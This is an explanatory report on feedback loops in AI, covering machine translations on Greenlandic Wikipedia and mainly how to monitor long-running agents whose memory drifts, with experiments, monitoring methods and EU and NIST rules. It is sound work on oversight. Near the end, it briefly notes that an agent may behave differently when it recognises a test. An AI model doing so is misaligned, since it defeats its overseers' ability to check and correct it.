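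Evidence is missing on what later models learned from these pages. Developers commonly train multilingual models on Wikipedia, according to *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), which audited its language editions and found quality problems across them. Machine translations also get into other training collections. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a collection of web pages used to train the multilingual model mT5. At least 29.8% of the documents (42,765) appeared to be machine-translated, judging mostly by web addresses that suggested automatically generated versions of a site in many languages. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew.

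So some models have very likely trained on bad Greenlandic. But nobody has shown that this made their Greenlandic worse, let alone that quality fell from one generation of machine translators to the next. Translators may well have improved over the same period for other reasons, in which case the loop would only have slowed the improvement. To show the effect, researchers would have to train a translator with and without the suspect pages and have Greenlandic speakers judge the results.

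The theory gives some reason to worry about small languages. If people write only one in 50 new pages, Taori and Hashimoto's limit on amplification is 50 times $\delta$, which is too high to offer much protection. Their result also assumes that the human contributions are sound. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) proves that if the supposedly real data have a constant bias, repeated training settles on the biased version of the language. A developer who treats every Wikipedia page as human writing could end up training on such data.

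Engineers saw this risk long before anyone raised it about Greenlandic. Taori and Hashimoto mention that researchers at Google had started putting hidden marks in the company's machine translations because they worried that its software was learning from its own output on the web. The marks help the company that made the translations, but other developers can use them to filter out the text only if they know how to detect them.

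The Language Committee accepted the proposal to close the edition on 12 September 2025. It cited the lack of a community, the apparently negative attitude in Greenland and the risk of harm to the language, but not any effect on later models. Nobody has yet shown a complete loop, so there is no detection delay to calculate. The closure should stop new machine translations from appearing there, but it doesn't remove the old ones from training collections.

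## Monitoring long-running AI agents

The goblin habit spread through training, which takes months. A language model working as an agent can enter a feedback loop without any retraining. An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and a long-running agent keeps working for days or months. It responds to files, notes and surroundings that it has changed, so its output can become its input within minutes.

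### How an agent feeds itself

Suppose an agent orders ingredients for a chain of restaurants and writes a note after each delivery. In the first week, supplier B is late once, and the agent writes that B was late on Monday. A month later, it condenses its notes to save space, and the line becomes "B is often late". The agent orders less from B and eventually stops, so it sees no new deliveries that could correct the note. A single late delivery was enough to start this loop. A lender that never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid has the same problem, known as selective labels.

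*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the change in the note semantic drift and attributes it mainly to repeated summarising. In procedural drift, an agent reinforces a poor method, for example by storing a clumsy workaround for a simple request to another program and then using it every time. In goal drift, biases accumulated in memory gradually pull the agent away from its original instructions.

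Files and code can have the same effect as notes. A coding agent that gets around a bug by adding a special case may later read that code as an example of how the project does things, and add more special cases. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes the same effect in conversation histories and in memory shared by several agents, where one needlessly long answer sets a precedent for more. When agents exchange messages, one may send a guess to a second, see it repeated in the second agent's report, and take the report as independent confirmation.

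Other loops run through people and markets. If the ordering agent buys a lot of basil in a small market, the price rises, and if the agent treats rising prices as a sign of shortage, it will buy even more. When restaurant managers' requests for supplier B keep failing, they will stop making them, and the agent's records will then show no demand for B. Older software could also be in such loops, but its designers usually knew what its inputs were. An agent with a browser and a folder of notes can be in several unplanned loops at once.

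### Experiments on memory

The best experimental evidence concerns mistakes stored in memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networks of internet-connected devices. For each task, the agent looked up one to four similar past tasks and used them as examples. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old.

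The agents started with 100 or 180 stored examples, and the researchers compared four rules for adding finished tasks to them. These are the agents' success rates:

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
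| Work that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On health-record and driving tasks, the agent performed worse when it stored every new example than when it stored none, even though storing them all gave it over ten times as many examples. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent copied the stored answer, including any mistakes.

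To isolate the effect of the mistakes, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same past tasks as examples, but replaced the paths the agent had stored with the correct ones. The agent did better with the correct paths. When it stored everything, or everything a language model approved, the gap widened over the run.

This is good evidence of a complete loop, because the agent's output went into its memory, and replacing its errors there changed what it did next. It's less clear how much the errors compounded. The gap may have widened partly because the correct examples became more useful, since a larger memory contains closer matches. The loop was also tested only on a fixed list of 2,000 cases, not in a car on the road.

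Deleting a bad memory may not stop such a loop if the agent also draws general lessons from its experience. Suppose a household robot stores the rule "always look in the fridge first" and follows it for 20 tasks before an engineer deletes it. The 20 task records still show the robot going to the fridge first, so it may write the same rule again the next time it looks for lessons in them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

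Researchers gave agents ten rounds of 50 practice tasks on household chores in a text game, online shopping and school science. After each round, they froze the agents' memories and tested them on new tasks. In one comparison, the agents wrote lessons for the task at hand, then either stored the lessons or discarded them and kept only the record of what had happened.

Throwing the lessons away raised success rates in all four settings where the researchers tested agents with and without them. With the model Llama-4-Scout, agents completed 54.7% of the chores without stored lessons and 26.7% with them. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. A basic Llama-4-Scout agent with no memory of earlier tasks completed 29.3%, so the agent that stored its lessons had gained nothing from ten rounds of practice.

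These results show that stored lessons can do harm, but the harm may not come from a feedback loop. A bad lesson can lower the score each time the agent reads it, even if it never leads to another bad lesson. In a separate shopping test, Wang and colleagues gave an agent a fixed set of lessons that GPT-5.5 had vetted, and its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The agent couldn't add to that set, so the lessons themselves probably caused the drop.

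Wang and colleagues also traced where stored lessons came from. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent failed more often on tasks where it used that lesson. In most settings, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged, in one case by 55 percentage points. This is consistent with error reproduction, but an agent may look up certain lessons when a task is hard, so those lessons could be flagged because of the task's difficulty. The researchers therefore treat the result as descriptive.

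An agent's memory of a user, even when accurate, can affect tasks to which it is irrelevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's traits, such as thrift or impatience, and then tasks where those traits should not have mattered. Across eight models, the agents chose worse tool settings 38% to 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers had repeatedly refined their 105 scenarios to provoke the fault, so it is probably much rarer in ordinary use. They also wrote the memories, so the experiment tested only how memories affect actions, not how agents form them.

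There is little evidence from real deployments. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that was deployed for 23 days and operated on 19 of them, and acknowledges that the evidence is limited. No one seems to have published proof of a self-reinforcing loop in an agent doing real work over months. The case for the monitoring methods below therefore rests on laboratory tests and on the history of older systems.

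### Copies with less history

Feedback loops are easier to test for in agents than in the older cases. Nobody could rerun 2012 in Los Angeles without the crime forecasts, but an engineer can copy an agent, clear the copy's memory and give both the same task. If the original avoids a supplier that the copy uses, the agent's history has changed its behaviour.

The operator has to pay for the extra runs and build a test environment in which the copy can't place real orders. Each version also needs several runs, because an agent may handle the same task differently each time. The operator could test a random 1% of tasks to keep the cost down.

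A difference between the two isn't necessarily a fault, since agents have memories so that they can learn. If B really is unreliable, for example, the fresh copy will do worse. An empty memory also gives the copy less to read, which may affect it in other ways, so the comparison is fairer with neutral memories like those Dabas and colleagues used.

A fresh copy also can't reveal a loop that runs through the outside world. It reads the same code, sees the same basil prices, and serves the same managers who have stopped asking for supplier B. Engineers can restore old files before the test, but they can't return the market to its earlier state.

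If the copy does behave differently, the operator will want to know which memory is responsible. Reading the memories may not reveal this, because a memory's content isn't a reliable guide to its effect, as *DriftGuard* (2026) argues. Rerunning the task without each memory in turn would be more direct, but too slow while a user waits. *DriftGuard* proposes a detector that estimates each memory's effect without reruns at the time of use. Its tests used simulated attacks on agents, so the detector may work less well on mistakes that build up by accident.

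Saved earlier versions of an agent help show when a change began. An operator who saves the agent's memory and settings every week for a year can find the week in which a lasting habit appeared with about six comparisons, by repeatedly testing the middle snapshot of the remaining period. This requires the old model to stay available, and companies retire models. If both the model and the memory have changed, the operator should also test the old memory with the new model and the new memory with the old model, to see which caused the difference.

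An old version of the agent may do worse because it is out of date, for example if it lacks information about a new supplier. And if the agent already had the habit when the operator saved the first snapshot, every comparison will look normal.

### Marking the agent's own outputs

A precaution that takes less work is to label everything the agent writes with the agent's name, the time, and the model version. The operator can then measure how much of what the agent reads is its own writing. If that share rises from 10% to 60% over two months, the agent is relying more on its own writing, even if every answer still looks fine. The operator can also use the labels to catch false confirmation, such as when a second agent's report seems to support the first agent's guess but is actually based on it.

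Operators can easily label notes and files in their own systems, but labels are much less reliable elsewhere, because a person may retype a sentence or another agent may paraphrase it. Hidden marks in the text itself, like those Google put in its machine translations, are also fragile. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards body NIST, cites warnings from researchers that users can easily remove such marks.

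Labels should also record what the agent had read before it wrote something. Wang and colleagues kept a list of the stored lessons behind each task record, even after deleting the lessons. But such lists soon become less useful. Suppose 10% of an agent's records come from a bad rule, and it reads five random records before writing each new one. Then 41% of the new records will have at least one source that came from the bad rule. If the agent next works only from those new records, the share with an affected source rises to 93%. Nearly every record then carries a warning, and the operator needs an experiment to find out which ones matter.

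### Random holdouts

The real agent has to take different actions some of the time to learn how suppliers and customers would react to them. The restaurant chain could send a random 5% of its orders to a randomly chosen supplier, much as lenders approve some loans at random. If 30 of those orders go to supplier B over a few months and 27 arrive on time, B's true on-time rate is probably between 74% and 97%, and the note that B is often late is wrong.

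This makes some of the chain's deliveries worse. The agent's software should record the probability of each random choice, so that analysts can weight the results as Stripe did with its released payments. Random choices are suitable only when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, so an agent should not choose at random whether to delete files or send legal letters.

An operator can apply the same idea to memory by leaving out a randomly chosen note on some tasks. Over many tasks, the difference between the agent's behaviour with and without the note measures the note's effect. This is safer than random actions because the agent still chooses what to do. The method fails if several notes repeat the same claim, since removing one then changes nothing.

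Random orders, like Twitter's control group, can't be used to detect an effect that reaches everyone, such as a rise in the price of basil. To detect that kind of effect, the chain would have to keep the agent out of some towns for comparison.

### A measure of success outside the agent's reach

Most of these comparisons can show that an agent has changed, but not whether it has gotten worse. To judge that, the operator needs a measure the agent can't influence. If the ordering agent keeps the delivery log and the chain judges the agent by that log, any mistakes it makes in the log will distort its score. Kitchen staff could instead count what arrives at a few restaurants each week.

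In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, agents deleted memories that had seldom led to good results, and whether this helped depended on how the results were judged. When results were checked against the correct answer, deletion raised the network agent's success rate from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged them, deletion lowered the rate from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the model sometimes threw out good examples. An operator who uses one language model to check another's memory could therefore make the agent perform worse.

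In deployment, the correct answers needed to check an agent's work are often unavailable or arrive late. Checking a sample by hand takes skilled staff. An agent can also do well on one measure while causing harm that the measure doesn't capture. For example, when an agent orders ingredients for a restaurant, kitchen staff can confirm that the basil arrived, but not that the agent treated each supplier fairly.

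People can also unintentionally skew a measure in the agent's favor. If customers who dislike an agent stop using it, the average rating from those who remain will rise. The operator should therefore also contact a sample of customers who have left.

### Complaints

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Italian Wikipedia patrollers noticed that the site's software treated a common verb as laughter, and a complaint from BuzzFeed's chief executive prompted Facebook to look at negative comments. For an agent, useful sources of complaints include the people affected by its actions. Supplier B could settle the matter with one email if it knew that an agent had stopped ordering from it and whom to write to.

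Monitoring mainly takes staff time, because someone with the authority to pause the agent has to read the complaints and look for patterns. Meta's alert about the Colombian cartoon did little good because nobody acted on it promptly.

Complaints are a poor guide to how common a problem is. According to Rao and colleagues, participants in NIST's workshops warned that users ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. People also can't complain about an offer they never received, so complaints are least useful for detecting selective labels.

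### Logs that outsiders can read

Monitoring an agent depends on records. Xie and colleagues want every operator to save the model version, the action and any human override. An agent's log also needs to include the task and the memories and files that the agent read. *Springdrift* argues that people can't trust a long-lived agent unless they can reconstruct its decisions afterwards. Its system keeps logs that let engineers replay a decision.

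Outsiders need access to an agent while it is still in use. RAND's evaluation of the first version of the Chicago police's risk scores came out when the department was already using the fifth version. A company could give a few independent researchers continuous access under a confidentiality agreement that lets them publish their findings.

Logs contain personal data and trade secrets, and removing names may not be enough to protect users' identities. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help identify its users. An agent's records may also be spread across several companies' systems, and companies may be reluctant to disclose anything embarrassing.

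A complete technical log can still leave out how people oversaw the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible, or from supervision that was only a formality. For example, a log may show that a manager approved an order, but not that the manager approved 200 orders in a minute without reading them.

### How many outputs to count

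Comparing two versions of an agent often comes down to counting how often each does something. Suppose a habit appears in 0.1% of the old version's outputs and 0.275% of the new version's, a rise of 175%. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, the number of outputs needed from each version is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.00374}{0.00175^2} \approx 9{,}600.$$

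The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. In two samples of 9,600 outputs each, the habit would appear about 10 times in one and 26 times in the other. A popular chatbot produces 9,600 outputs very quickly, but an agent that writes 50 reports a day would need more than six months.

Tracking more habits doesn't require a much larger sample. An operator who tracks 1,000 words at the 5% level should expect about 50 false alarms even if nothing has changed. Cutting the false-alarm risk to 0.005% for each word keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5% and raises the sample needed only to about 29,000.

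The calculation assumes that outputs are independent, but an agent that rereads its own notes can repeat one odd phrase throughout a project. If each project has 50 outputs and the correlation between outputs within a project is 0.1, the operator needs 5.9 times as many outputs, or about 57,000 instead of 9,600.

Counting takes fairly little effort, but knowing what to count is hard. A word counter would detect repeated mentions of goblins, but not an agent that has stopped ordering from supplier B, because no single order looks odd. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant told NIST. Operators can start with broad measures of what the agent does, such as its spending by supplier, the tools it uses and the length of its messages. They can then compare a random sample of its outputs with those of a fresh copy of the agent, and add whatever stands out to the list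 of things they measure.

### Where the older cases are a poor guide

PredPol updated its forecasts once a day, and the hospital in the intensive-care example retrained its model after five years. An agent, however, can reuse a mistake in its next task. If it handles 500 tasks a day, it could repeat an error thousands of times before anyone reads a weekly report. Some checks therefore have to run automatically and be able to pause the agent, like the "circuit breaker" Meta promised for its image banks.

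Agents are also more varied than credit scores. A credit score is a single number, so researchers could compare borrowers just above a cut-off with those just below it. An agent's outputs may include emails, code and purchases, and its decisions usually have no such cut-off. Two companies that use the same agent will give it different histories, so a clean test at one is only weak evidence about the other. An agent may also be able to affect its own monitoring, for example by behaving differently when it recognises a test.

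### European and American rules

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on sale or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence later inputs, and must address any loops that remain.

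The rule covers only high-risk systems, such as software that scores people's creditworthiness or forms part of certain regulated products, so it does not apply to an agent that orders basil. It is also unclear whether an agent "continues to learn" if its memory grows while the underlying model stays the same. A company could argue that learning means changing the model, but memory creates the kind of loop that the rule describes.

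That argument might not help the company much. The same paragraph requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of the shifts in input data that a robust system should withstand.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

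Most systems already in use by then are exempt until their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Behavioural drift caused by an agent's memory is arguably not a design change, so an old agent's behaviour could change greatly without the agent losing its exemption.

Article 72 of the Act, which covers monitoring after sale, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 72* page. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, including other devices and software, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page. This requirement could cover feedback loops between agents.

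Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement doesn't cover it. It probably has little effect for now, since the postponement does cover the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements that providers must monitor against. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must also record logs automatically throughout their lifetime, starting on the same postponed dates as the feedback-loop rule. But organisations that use the systems have to keep those logs for only six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP. That is too short for slow loops such as Facebook's, where the first internal evidence about negative comments came ten months after the ranking change.

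Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, according to the law firm CMS. A slow feedback loop may never trigger this duty, because its harm can be spread thinly over many people and its cause is hard to establish.

The 2026 regulation gives outsiders some indirect help. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises that system. The Office can order access, require the company to keep its data, and act on complaints, so members of the public who can't read the logs can ask the Office to do so. The regulation also lets companies use sensitive personal data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, to check for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", though it doesn't require them to check.

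NIST's report, by contrast, contains no binding rules. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers to identify gaps in current monitoring. They found no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and list problems with performance baselines, reliable correct answers and scattered logs. They also describe feedback loops between people and AI as under-researched. Workshop participants used that term broadly, to include using customers' comments to improve a model. But one asked how to document the ways users change their behaviour because of these systems, which an agent's own logs can only partly show.
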